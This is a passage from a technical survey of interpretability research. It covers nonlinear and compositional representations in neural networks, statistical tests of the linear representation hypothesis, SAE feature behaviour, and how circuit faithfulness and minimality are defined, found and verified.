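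gives the size of a number along one axis and its last digit by the angle in the other two. A linear probe can read $n$ exactly from the first coordinate, so good probe accuracy doesn't show that a representation is straight. Steering can reveal the curve. The midpoint between the vectors for 20 and 25 is $(22.5,0,0)$, which is on the axis of the spiral and has no angle at all. A model that reads the last digit from the angle would get no information from it.

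The theorems that predict linear structure apply to the final layer and concern the odds between output tokens. They don't rule out nonlinear representations of other features in that layer, such as a number's position on a spiral. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers have reported nonlinear representations most often in the final layer.

Allowing features to be subspaces doesn't account for every counterexample. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single activation vector. Lee and colleagues report that these networks encode a token's position in concentric layers, so a vector's magnitude matters as well as its direction.

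Similarly, the decimal number 3.14 stores the digits 3, 1 and 4, with each digit's place determining its size. A nonlinear procedure can recover them by repeatedly reading the digit with the largest place value and subtracting its contribution. But no linear function returns the middle digit. As the stored number increases from 2.84 to 2.94 to 3.04, the middle digit goes from 8 to 9 to 0, and a linear function can't rise and then fall. All three digits share one axis, so we can't give each its own subspace. If a network stores positions like this, it is a counterexample to the subspace version too. Transformers may not do the same, since they keep a separate activation for each token.

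### When relations are linear

In the experiments described earlier, Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map from subject to object worked only for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data. The equation was

$$h^{(L)}_{\text{object}}=W\,h^{(l)}_{\text{subject}}+b,$$

where $l$ is an intermediate layer and $L$ is the last one. This fits the definition of Lee and colleagues if the label is the object's vector. A matrix $W$ with thousands of rows and columns could fit a few hundred pairs exactly even if there were no pattern, so only pairs that played no part in fitting it can count as evidence.

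A model can learn a relation well without storing it in a form that a linear map captures, so the failures don't necessarily mean that the models never learned the rarer facts. Hernandez and colleagues had already found that linear maps capture countries and capitals well but companies and chief executives poorly, even though the models had learned both relations well.

The link to frequency is more useful than another example for or against the LRH because we can use it to predict where the hypothesis will fail. One could test whether frequency is the cause by training two networks on the same facts but varying how often each subject appears with its object. If it is, the relations that become linear should differ between the two networks in line with those frequencies.

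### Statistical tests and their null hypotheses

A few researchers have turned the LRH into a statistical hypothesis. A statistical test rejects a null hypothesis when the data would be very surprising if that hypothesis were true, so the conclusion depends on which null hypothesis is used.

Lee and colleagues describe two examples from 2025. Reizinger and colleagues used photographs that people had annotated with properties such as whether an object is large or where it is in the picture. They tested whether linear decoders could predict these properties significantly better than chance from the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Guo and colleagues compared embeddings with attributes such as gender, age and occupation, then shuffled the pairings. A linear model fitted the real pairs better than the shuffled ones.

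In both tests, the null hypothesis is roughly that the property and the vectors are unrelated. Rejecting it shows that a linear function can extract some information about the property, which is much weaker than showing that the property is linearly represented. With 10,000 independent test images and two equally common classes, an accuracy of 55% is ten standard errors above chance, although the decoder is wrong on 45% of the images. In OthelloGPT, linear probes for black, white and empty reached 75% accuracy, well above the 62% that Nanda and colleagues got by always choosing the most common state of each square at that point in the game. Someone testing against chance would have concluded that the representation was linear, but most of the advantage could come from recognising empty squares.

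Other null hypotheses cause other problems. Lee and colleagues give the example of rejecting the hypothesis that embeddings follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Vectors can depart from this distribution in many ways unrelated to linear features. Some tests also depend on assumptions about how the data arose. Reizinger and colleagues, for instance, assume that the hidden factors behind the images follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on a sphere. This assumption is hard to check for real photographs.

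Lee and colleagues conclude that such tests can't establish that an embedding space is linear. For a single feature, however, their definition suggests a better null hypothesis, that the probe's error rate is above the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Suppose a probe makes 10 mistakes on 1,000 independent held-out inputs. The 95% upper confidence limit for its error rate is about 1.7%, so we can reject the null hypothesis for $\varepsilon=2\%$ but not for $\varepsilon=1.5\%$. This calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. The 64 squares of one Othello board are not, so a test on OthelloGPT should count games rather than squares.

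## Whether representations combine compositionally

Testing one feature at a time doesn't show how a network represents several together, or whether it can represent a combination it has never seen. Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of the parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) points out that this definition excludes very little, because it allows any function from the parts and their arrangement to the whole. Even a list that gives "kick the bucket" its own meaning qualifies, since it is a function of the words. Compositionality is testable only if we restrict how the parts can combine.

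### Adding the parts

The simplest restriction is addition. Suppose each input has $k$ attributes, such as colour and shape, and $c_i$ is the value of attribute $i$. The representation is additively compositional if there is one vector $u_{i,c}$ for each value of each attribute such that

$$h(c_1,\dots,c_k)=\sum_{i=1}^k u_{i,c_i}.$$

With three attributes of ten values each, 30 vectors then predict 1,000 representations. For two colours and two shapes, the definition implies that

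$$h(\text{red square})+h(\text{blue circle})=h(\text{red circle})+h(\text{blue square}),$$

and any clear departure from this equation refutes it. The equation also limits linear probes. The probe's readings for the two inputs on the left must have the same sum as its readings for the two on the right, so they can't both be above a threshold while the other two are below it. If a linear probe can pick out red squares and blue circles but reject red circles and blue squares, the representation isn't additive in colour and shape.

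We have to choose the parts in advance. If "red square" could itself be a part, every combination could have its own vector and every representation would be additive.

Addition also fails to record which features belong together when there is more than one object. Let red be $(1,0,0,0)$, blue $(0,1,0,0)$, square $(0,0,1,0)$ and circle $(0,0,0,1)$. The vectors for a red square and a blue circle sum to $(1,1,1,1)$, and so do those for a blue square and a red circle. No later layer can distinguish the two scenes from this sum. A network that distinguishes them must bind each colour to its shape.

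### Ways to bind

One solution is a neuron for every combination. With four colours and four shapes this takes 16 neurons, and the two scenes activate different pairs of them. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) borrows several codes, including this one, from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. A compositional code instead has a neuron for each colour and each shape, 8 in all. A dense code numbers the 16 combinations in binary with only 4 neurons, but a linear probe generally can't read the colour or the shape from it.

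Olah calls the dense code maximal superposition and argues that superposition and composition compete. A set of $m$ binary neurons has $2^m$ patterns of activity. If $n$ yes-or-no features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so at most $m$ features fit. If only one item is ever present at a time, the same neurons can store $2^m$ items, although retrieving them takes a nonlinear decoder. Sparse features fall between these two cases because most combinations of them never occur, which leaves patterns free for other features.

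The 16-neuron code also shows that a representation can have linearly readable attributes without being additive. A probe can detect red by summing the four neurons for red shapes, but the equation for red squares and blue circles fails because the vectors for all four combinations are perpendicular to each other.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey cheaper ways to bind, which mostly use matrices, tensors or references between tokens. In matrix binding, two fixed matrices $A$ and $B$ mark which object a feature belongs to. If $x$ is the sum of the first object's features and $y$ the sum of the second's, the representation is

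$$r=Ax+By.$$

Swapping the colours of the red square and the blue circle now changes $r$ by $(A-B)(\text{blue}-\text{red})$, which is zero only if $A$ and $B$ map the difference between the colours to the same vector. If $A$ and $B$ are random rotations in a high-dimensional space, $A\,\text{red}$ and $B\,\text{red}$ are nearly perpendicular, and the component of $r$ along $A\,\text{red}$ shows whether the first object is red. This requires twice as many directions, which increases interference.

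The same method can represent trees. Suppose a node with children $c_1$ and $c_2$ has the vector $M_1c_1+M_2c_2$. Then the vector for the first child of its second child is multiplied by $M_2M_1$, and the vector for the second child of its first child by $M_1M_2$. These products usually differ, so the position in the tree is preserved.

Tensor binding multiplies every coordinate of the colour vector by every coordinate of the shape vector. With two colours at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and two shapes likewise, this gives four numbers, one for each combination of colour and shape. In general, the number of dimensions in the result is the product of the numbers of dimensions in the two vectors. A transformer can also bind by reference, for example by attaching one arbitrary ID vector to the tokens "red" and "square" and another to "blue" and "circle". Wattenberg and Viégas warn that such ID vectors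 have no meaning in terms of the input or output, so a search for interpretable directions could miss them.

Wattenberg and Viégas also predict that an SAE trained on matrix-bound vectors of the form $x+Ay$ should learn both $\text{red}$ and $A\,\text{red}$, which they call *echo features*. Echoes could explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is sometimes not the best one for steering it. For example, a probe might detect toxic text through a toxicity feature copied from the previous token, while the model's next word depends mainly on the current token. Attention does something similar to matrix binding when it copies information between positions, but they leave open whether real networks produce echoes.

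Matrix binding is additive if we count "red, in the first object" as a part, so the two scenes refute additivity only for one choice of parts. Matrix binding also requires a single matrix to map every feature to its echo. This requirement can be tested only if there are more features than dimensions, because when the feature vectors are linearly independent, there is always a matrix that maps them to their echoes, whatever the echoes are.

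### Two measures of compositionality

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposes to measure how far a representation is from the nearest compositional one. The experimenter describes each input $x$ as a tree of parts $d_x$, such as $\langle\text{red},\text{square}\rangle$, and chooses a distance $\delta$ and a composition function $*$. Every basic part $i$ gets a vector $\eta_i$, and the composed vectors follow from

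$$\hat f(i)=\eta_i,\qquad \hat f(\langle d,d'\rangle)=\hat f(d)*\hat f(d').$$

The tree reconstruction error (TRE) is the average distance that remains after fitting the vectors:

$$\text{TRE}=\frac1n\sum_x\delta\big(f(x),\hat f_{\eta^*}(d_x)\big),\qquad \eta^*=\arg\min_\eta\sum_x\delta\big(f(x),\hat f_\eta(d_x)\big).$$

Suppose a network represents each coloured shape by a single number: 3 for a red square, 1 for a red circle, 2 for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle. With $*$ as addition, setting red to 1, square to 2, and blue and circle to 0 reproduces all four numbers, so the TRE is zero. If the blue circle is 4 instead, no assignment reproduces all four. One of the best assignments gives 2 for both red shapes and 3 for both blue ones. It is off by 1 for every shape, so the TRE is 1.

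Andreas proves that the choice of $*$ can make the measure trivial. If every input has a different tree, some composition function achieves a TRE of zero, because it can look up the correct output for each pair of parts.

Andreas computed the TRE of two-word phrases, using addition to compose the word vectors and cosine distance to measure the error, and compared it with people's ratings of how compositional the phrases' meanings are. The correlation was weak ($-0.34$) but in the expected direction, with lower errors for phrases rated more compositional. "Polo shirt" and "research project" had some of the lowest errors, and "nest egg" and "lip service" some of the highest.

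Low error can also mean that a representation carries very little information. In another experiment, Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks, in which a speaker described two objects to a listener in an invented code. He held out a third of the possible object pairs. Addition can't bind here either, so he used $A\theta+B\theta'$ as the composition function. Codes with a lower TRE had a smaller performance gap between familiar and new objects ($r=0.50$), but they also earned lower rewards ($r=0.57$). For example, a speaker that always sends the same message has a perfectly compositional code and no gap. A low TRE also wasn't necessary for generalisation, since two codes with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned nearly the same reward on new objects, 0.61 and 0.59.

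Later work changed some of these choices. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides the TRE for the real attributes by the TRE for randomly assigned ones, because some representations are easier to decompose than others regardless of the attributes. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) takes the vectors for the parts of a phrase from the language model and fits only the composition function.

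Elmoznino and colleagues don't choose the parts in advance. They look for the shortest program that outputs the whole table of activations $Z$, and assume that it first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each activation and then translates the sentences into vectors. If $W$ is the list of sentences, $p_w$ the probability distribution used to compress them and $f$ the translation, the score is

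$$C(Z)=\frac{K(Z)}{K(Z\mid W)}=\frac{K(p_w)+K(W\mid p_w)+K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)}{K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)}.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, or that produces it given another object. $K(Z\mid W,f)$ is the length of the shortest program that corrects the translation's errors. The score is high if the representation can express a lot but the translation is simple.

For example, suppose 10,000 activations are each described by three symbols from a vocabulary of ten. The sentences take about 100,000 bits. If each symbol has its own 1,000-bit vector and $f$ concatenates the three vectors, $f$ takes about 10,000 bits and the score is about 11. If each of the 1,000 possible sentences has an unrelated 3,000-bit vector, $f$ is a table of 3 million bits and the score is about 1.03. (Both scores ignore the smaller terms.) A constant representation scores about 1, so the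 speaker that always sends the same message doesn't score well on this measure.

The score depends on how many inputs we use. With ten times as many, the scores in the example rise to about 101 and 1.33, so comparisons need the same number of inputs. The score also can't be computed exactly, because nobody can search through all possible programs, and any estimate depends on the compression method and the numerical precision. Smooth representations score low because discrete symbols describe them poorly. Since the method finds the symbols itself, a high score doesn't mean the parts are colours and shapes. To test for those parts, Elmoznino and colleagues offer a version in which the experimenter supplies $W$.

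### Predicting combinations that were left out

We can test additivity by fitting the vectors on some combinations and predicting others. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, did this with 2,458 sentences from a dataset of requests to digital assistants. Each sentence had labels for three or four of 47 concepts, such as a location or a film genre. They averaged the embeddings of sentences with the same combination of concepts, then predicted each of the 90 averages from the other 89. As a baseline, they randomly reassigned the combinations 100 times.

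The table shows the cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors, and how often the true vector was among the five closest to the prediction.

| Embedding | Cosine, real | Cosine, permuted | In top 5, real | In top 5, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI embedding | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

The permuted baseline is essential because Llama's vectors all point in similar directions. Llama's cosine of 0.94 is much higher than SBERT's 0.78, but most of it remains when the concepts are wrong. The results show that adding concept vectors predicts something about new combinations. They don't rule out other operations, and about half of the true vectors weren't among the five closest.

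Guo and colleagues also conclude that additivity increases during training, based on versions of the language model BERT saved at different stages, but their results are less clear. In the untrained network, the real and permuted cosines were both 0.988. The gap between them was 0.11 after 20,000 training steps but fell to 0.04 after two million. The untrained network also placed the true vector in the top five 44% of the time, compared with 48% at the end of training. Sentences that mention the same concepts tend to share words, and this alone might explain the untrained network's score.

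They also report that additivity drops at SBERT's last layer, where the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78. But the permuted cosine falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage of the real concepts grows from 0.11 to 0.29.

Other kinds of data gave mixed results. When people who rate films were grouped into 14 combinations of gender and age, predictions of the groups' average embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the actual embeddings. For 278 words made of a root and suffixes, such as "weightily", the cosine similarity for word2vec embeddings was only 0.44, although this was still higher than for every permutation.

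*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) tests invented compounds such as "zoodough", which are unlikely to appear in any training data. The embeddings of these compounds were about as predictable from their parts as those of existing compounds. The paper infers that compositionality comes from the architecture and not from the training data. But training on other compounds could have taught the model a general way to combine words. Repeating the test on an untrained model would distinguish between the two explanations.

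### When generalisation requires additivity

A network might have to be additive in order to handle new combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a result of this kind for linear classifiers trained on a fixed representation. They require that

- some activation exists for every combination that the classifiers would label correctly
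- classifiers trained on any permitted subset of the combinations are right about all of them
- the classifiers assign the same probabilities whichever permitted subset they learned from.

For yes-or-no attributes and classifiers trained by gradient descent with the usual logistic loss, the representation must then be additive, and the difference vectors of separate attributes, such as red minus blue and circle minus square, must be perpendicular. The proof covers two kinds of permitted subset: those containing one more than half of all combinations, and those containing one combination plus the $k$ others that differ from it in a single attribute. In the same setting, these two properties are also sufficient.

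Additivity isn't enough for a classifier to generalise to unseen combinations. For example, we can place the blue square at $(0,0)$, the red square at $(1,0)$, the blue circle at $(1,1)$ and the red circle at $(2,1)$. This arrangement is additive, and the readout $x-y$ gives 0 for both blue shapes and 1 for both red ones. If we train a colour classifier without the blue circle, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin, the line $x=0.5$ halfway between the two squares. The classifier gets the blue circle wrong because it is on the red side of this line. If we move the circles to $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, which makes the colour and shape differences perpendicular, the same boundary classifies all four correctly.

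The requirement that probabilities never change is strict, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. A real vision model is trained once and could handle new combinations without meeting this condition. The theory also describes each image by a single list of attributes, so it doesn't address which colour belongs to which object. In the theory, linear probes need at least $k$ dimensions to read $k$ attributes that combine freely. This lower bound fits Olah's argument that composition competes with superposition.

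Uselis and colleagues then tested image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three artificial datasets, PUG-Animal, dSprites and MPI3D. The objects in dSprites, for instance, vary in shape, orientation, size, colour and two coordinates of position. The researchers removed the directions in the embeddings that the probes don't use and equalised the variance along the rest. They then averaged the embeddings that share each attribute value and measured how much of the variance the sums of these averages explain. The sums explained 40 to 60% of the variance, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline, so the embeddings are only partly additive.

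They also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On every dataset, models with more additive embeddings were more accurate on the unseen combinations, and a randomly initialised model was among the worst on both measures. This agrees with the theory, but better training could improve both additivity and accuracy without one causing the other. Removing the non-additive part of the embeddings and retesting the probes would test this more directly.

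The average cosine similarity between difference vectors was about 0.54 within an attribute and about 0.1 between attributes. Unrelated directions would also score near zero, so the comparison with a randomly initialised model is more informative. That model's average between attributes was 0.32, which suggests that training makes the difference vectors of different attributes closer to perpendicular.

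### Sets of SAE features

If activations are sums of features and an SAE recovers those features, then adding a property to a description should add SAE features without removing any. Everything active on "shovel" should stay active on "yellow shovel". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns, placing up to five adjectives before each in the sentence "This is a shovel." Let $S_0$ be the set of SAE features active on the noun alone and $S_k$ the set active on the same noun after $k$ adjectives. They measured the share of features lost,

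$$R_k=\frac{|S_0\setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}.$$

If 50 features are active on "shovel" and 20 of these are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", the rate is 40%. In the language models tested, which had 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the rate was typically between 20 and 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network.

The SAE could be at fault even if the model is perfectly additive. Through the absorption described earlier, a single entry for "yellow shovel" could replace the separate features for "yellow" and "shovel". TopK SAEs also have a fixed number of active features, so each new one has to replace an old one.

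Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, showed similar losses. SAEs can pass the test in principle, since wide enough ones gave nearly the expected sets on artificial activations made by adding known directions.

Other evidence suggests that the model itself changes what it stores on the noun. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Perhaps the model had already used them and no longer needed them there. For about 80% of these features, the SAE's score on the noun before its nonlinearity was close to zero rather than strongly negative, so they had faded rather than been actively suppressed by the adjective. But many lost features had not been active in any earlier layer, and Bolik and colleagues leave the cause of the loss open.

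Testing the activations without an SAE would help to locate the fault. If the model is additive, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should change the activation by about the same vector as adding it to "cup". If the changes match but the sets of features don't, the fault is in the SAE. If the changes differ, the model isn't additive at that position. Replacing the adjective with a filler word would show how much of the loss comes just from moving the noun one token later.

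### Concepts as intersections

Features can also combine through logic instead of addition. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives each attribute $i$ a direction $w_i$ and a threshold $\tau_i$. An input with activation $h$ has the attribute if $w_i^\top h>\tau_i$, which means that $h$ lies in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the intersection of the half-spaces for its attributes.

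Suppose that reading four animals' activations along three directions gives these scores, and every threshold is 0.5.

| Animal | Flies | Lays eggs | Has feathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Penguin | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Bat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Trout | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

There are eight ways to choose from three attributes, but they give only five different groups of animals:

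- no attributes: all four animals
- flies: robin and bat
- lays eggs: robin, penguin and trout
- has feathers: robin and penguin, which also both lay eggs
- flies and has feathers: robin, which has all three attributes.

In formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, each group together with all the attributes its members share is called a formal concept. One concept is below another if its group is contained in the other's. The feathered animals are below the egg-layers, and the robin is below both the feathered and the flying animals. The concepts form a lattice, meaning that any two have a largest concept below both and a smallest concept above both. The smallest concept above "has feathers" and "flies" includes all four animals, because the robin, penguin and bat share no attribute. The lattice's version of "or" can therefore include inputs that belong to neither concept, such as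 the trout.

The lattice depends on the thresholds as well as the directions. If we raise the threshold for laying eggs to 0.75, the penguin no longer counts as an egg-layer, so the feathered animals no longer come below the egg-layers. Binding also remains a problem, because two scenes with the same activation are in all the same half-spaces.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to SAEs with ReLU, whose features are each active on one half-space. It proves that some finite set of half-spaces can separate a concept from everything else exactly when no non-member lies in the concept's convex hull (the smallest convex region containing all its members) or arbitrarily close to a point in it. If a network stores numbers in order along a line, half-spaces can't separate "odd" in this way, because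 2 lies between 1 and 3. In the XOR problem with inputs of 0 and 1, the half-spaces $x+y>0.5$ and $x+y<1.5$ together pick out the inputs with exactly one 1, which no single half-space can do.

Any table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, even a table made from an untrained network, so finding a lattice is not evidence for the hypothesis. Finding half-spaces that fit a concept is not evidence either, unless we limit their number. Many embedding models scale every vector to length 1, which puts all the vectors on a sphere. No point on a sphere lies in the convex hull of other points on it, so we can separate any finite group of inputs, however arbitrary, by using one half-space to exclude each non-member. A meaningful test would be to fix the attributes in advance, estimate one direction and threshold for each from some of the animals, and check whether the resulting lattice places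 the others correctly.

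## What makes a subgraph a circuit

The tests so far concern what a network's activations represent. When we call part of a network a circuit, we claim that its computation produces a particular behaviour. To test this, we have to run that part without the rest. But the components we keep still need inputs from the ones we removed, so a subgraph doesn't define a computation until we specify what replaces those inputs.

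### Running part of a network

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, describe a language model as a computation graph $G$. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge from one node to another means that the second uses the output of the first. A circuit $C$ is a subgraph that connects the input to the output. Let $\bar C$ be the rest of the graph and let $\alpha$ be the values we substitute for its outputs, so that the circuit's output on $x$ is $f_C(x\mid\bar C=\alpha)$. The circuit is faithful if

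$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[d\big(f_C(x\mid\bar C=\alpha),\,f_G(x)\big)\Big]\le\tau,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of inputs, $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are, and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

The three common replacement rules are zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero; mean ablation, which replaces it with the component's average output over a set of inputs; and resample ablation, which replaces it with the component's output on some other input. The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small and performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given a typical input, "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should predict "Mary". For resampling, researchers use the same sentence with three different names, so that no name is the right answer.

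The choice of rule can decide whether a component belongs to the circuit. Suppose a network outputs $a+b$, where $b$ is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half. If we leave $b$ out of the circuit, the average squared error is:

| Rule | Value used for $b$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 26 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 |
| Resampled | 4 or 6 at random | 2 |

With a tolerance of 1.5, $a$ alone is a faithful circuit under mean ablation but not under zero or resample ablation. Zero ablation removes everything $b$ contributes, while mean and resample ablation mainly remove the differences in $b$ between inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, see this as an advantage, because it separates the choice of a name from general grammar, which is the same in all the sentences. But it also means that the ablation rule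 partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

Miller and colleagues list five further choices, including the size of the components, the token positions affected, and whether to remove nodes, edges or whole paths. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices. When they varied the choices for IOI and two other published circuits, the faithfulness scores changed a lot.

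One of these choices is the direction of the test. We can run the network on the normal sentence and overwrite everything outside the circuit with values from the altered one, or run it on the altered sentence and restore the normal values inside the circuit. Both test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but in the second, the restored information can also reach the output through components outside the circuit. The first test blocks these routes because it overwrites those components.

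Another choice is between nodes and edges. If a circuit uses one of a node's ten outgoing edges, a test that keeps whole nodes also keeps the other nine. The researchers who found the IOI circuit specified its edges but tested its nodes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of test on circuits for copying text. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept all the outgoing edges of a circuit's nodes than when it kept only the circuit's own edges.

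The measure $d$ matters too. A common score for IOI is the percentage of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" that the circuit recovers. If a circuit recovers 0% on half of the sentences and 200% on the other half, it averages 100%, although it doesn't match the model on any sentence.

Removing components and restoring them can also give different rankings. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, looked for attention heads in Pythia-410M that respond to how often two symbols occur in a prompt. For one ordering of the symbols, they compared two methods of choosing 12 heads. Zeroing the first set removed 66% of the effect, and zeroing the second removed 70%. But when they patched in average outputs from prompts with the opposite counts, the first set reproduced the effect better, scoring 76% against 65%. Because the rest of the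 model was running normally, neither result shows that the 12 heads could produce the effect alone.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Because the whole network trivially counts as a faithful circuit, researchers usually ask for a minimal one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal", from weakest to strongest. A faithful circuit is

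- *quasi-minimal* if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful
- *locally minimal* if removing any single component makes it unfaithful
- *subset-minimal* if removing any group of one or more components makes it unfaithful
- *cardinally minimal* if no faithful circuit has fewer components.

Suppose three components output $a$, $p$ and $-p$, and the network outputs their sum, which is always $a$. With zero ablation, removing $a$, $p$ or $-p$ alone changes the output to $p-p=0$, $a-p$ or $a+p$ respectively, so the circuit $\{a,p,-p\}$ is locally minimal. But removing $p$ and $-p$ together leaves the output at $a$, so the circuit isn't subset-minimal.

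If we add a fourth component that always outputs zero, the circuit is only quasi-minimal, because removing $a$ still breaks it but removing the fourth component has no effect.

The two strongest notions differ if a network instead outputs $\max(a,\,b+c)$, where $a$ is positive and $b$ and $c$ are each half of $a$. The component $a$ produces the full output alone, and so does the pair $\{b,c\}$. The pair is subset-minimal, because $b$ or $c$ alone gives only half the output, but it isn't cardinally minimal, because $\{a\}$ is smaller.

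Hadad and colleagues use an example with six components that the network combines by XOR. For two binary inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the components are

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0,$$

and the output is $x_2$. They give $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ as a circuit that is quasi-minimal and nothing stronger. In fact it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output for some input. Only when we include $v_6$ does the circuit become merely quasi-minimal.

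Someone who checks components one at a time would conclude that $p$ and $-p$ are essential to the first network, and might look for a reason it needs them.

### The cost of finding one

Trying every possible circuit quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. A network with 31 components has about 2 billion subsets of components, and one with 72 has about $5\times10^{21}$. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the problem of finding a circuit are intractable for multi-layer perceptrons, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are false. Many versions remain intractable even if certain properties of the network or the circuit are kept small, or if an approximate answer is enough.

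It can be hard to tell whether a whole network is subset-minimal, even for a single input and a single sum. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of $n$ components, and on one input these outputs are integers. With zero ablation and no tolerance for error, we can remove a group of components exactly when their outputs sum to zero. Deciding whether such a group exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

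If a circuit must be faithful on all inputs, even checking one candidate is hard. Suppose a network evaluates a logical formula, and the proposed circuit always outputs 0. The circuit is faithful only if no input makes the formula true, and no efficient algorithm is known for deciding that.

Both are worst-case results, so they don't show that the networks people train are equally difficult. Still, they explain why most methods search greedily and aim for a weaker kind of minimality. Adolfi and colleagues introduced one such kind, quasi-minimality, because a binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with few tests, about ten for a network with 1,000 components. The search puts the components in order and looks for a point where removing the first $i$ leaves the circuit faithful but removing the first $i+1$ doesn't.

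The result may not be much use. Suppose the components output $p$, $0$, $-p$ and $a$, in that order. The search first tries removing the first two, which leaves $a-p$ and fails. It then tries removing only the first, which again leaves $a-p$ and fails, so it returns the whole network.

A greedy search instead tries to remove each component in turn and puts it back if the circuit becomes unfaithful. One pass over 1,000 components takes 1,000 tests. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but may take about 500,000 tests. In the example, the search removes the zero component and then gets stuck at $\{a,p,-p\}$.

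Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If removing a component from a larger circuit leaves it unfaithful, removing that component from a smaller one does too, so we don't need to try removing it again as part of a group. The network $a+p-p$ isn't monotonic, because $\{a\}$ is faithful and $\{a,p\}$ isn't.

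### Guarantees over a region of inputs

Most searches test faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that it holds for every input in a continuous region. They join the full network to a copy of the circuit, feed both the same input, and use a program called a verifier to compute bounds on the difference between their outputs. If the difference can't exceed a tolerance $\delta$, the circuit is *input-robust*:

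$$\|f_C(z\mid\bar C=\alpha)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }z\text{ in the region}.$$

They call a circuit *patching-robust* if it stays within $\delta$ when we give the removed components any values the network could produce on some input in a given region.

They tested the method on four small image networks. Each circuit had to match the network's output on three test images, usually of the same class, and on all versions of those images in which each pixel changed by at most a small amount. In the classification tasks, this output was the score for the correct class. For comparison, they ran the same greedy search but checked faithfulness only on the three unaltered images.

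| Network | Components | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that hold in the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% |

The circuits with a proof hold in the whole region by construction, but most of the sampled circuits don't. A circuit with a proof needs only a few more components than a sampled one, though it takes between 3 and 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second.

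The guarantee becomes less useful as the region grows, because the circuit can grow to include almost the whole network. When Hadad and colleagues let each MNIST pixel change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. When they doubled the permitted change for TaxiNet, circuits averaged 7.9 of the 8 filters. Patching-robustness can also require large circuits, such as 66 of the 72 filters for CIFAR-10.

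The guarantee also depends on the tolerance. For MNIST, the circuit's score for the correct digit could differ from the network's by up to 2, which can change the answer if two digits have similar scores. The MNIST network has only about 10,000 weights. Verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of weights, but Hadad and colleagues say transformers remain a major challenge.

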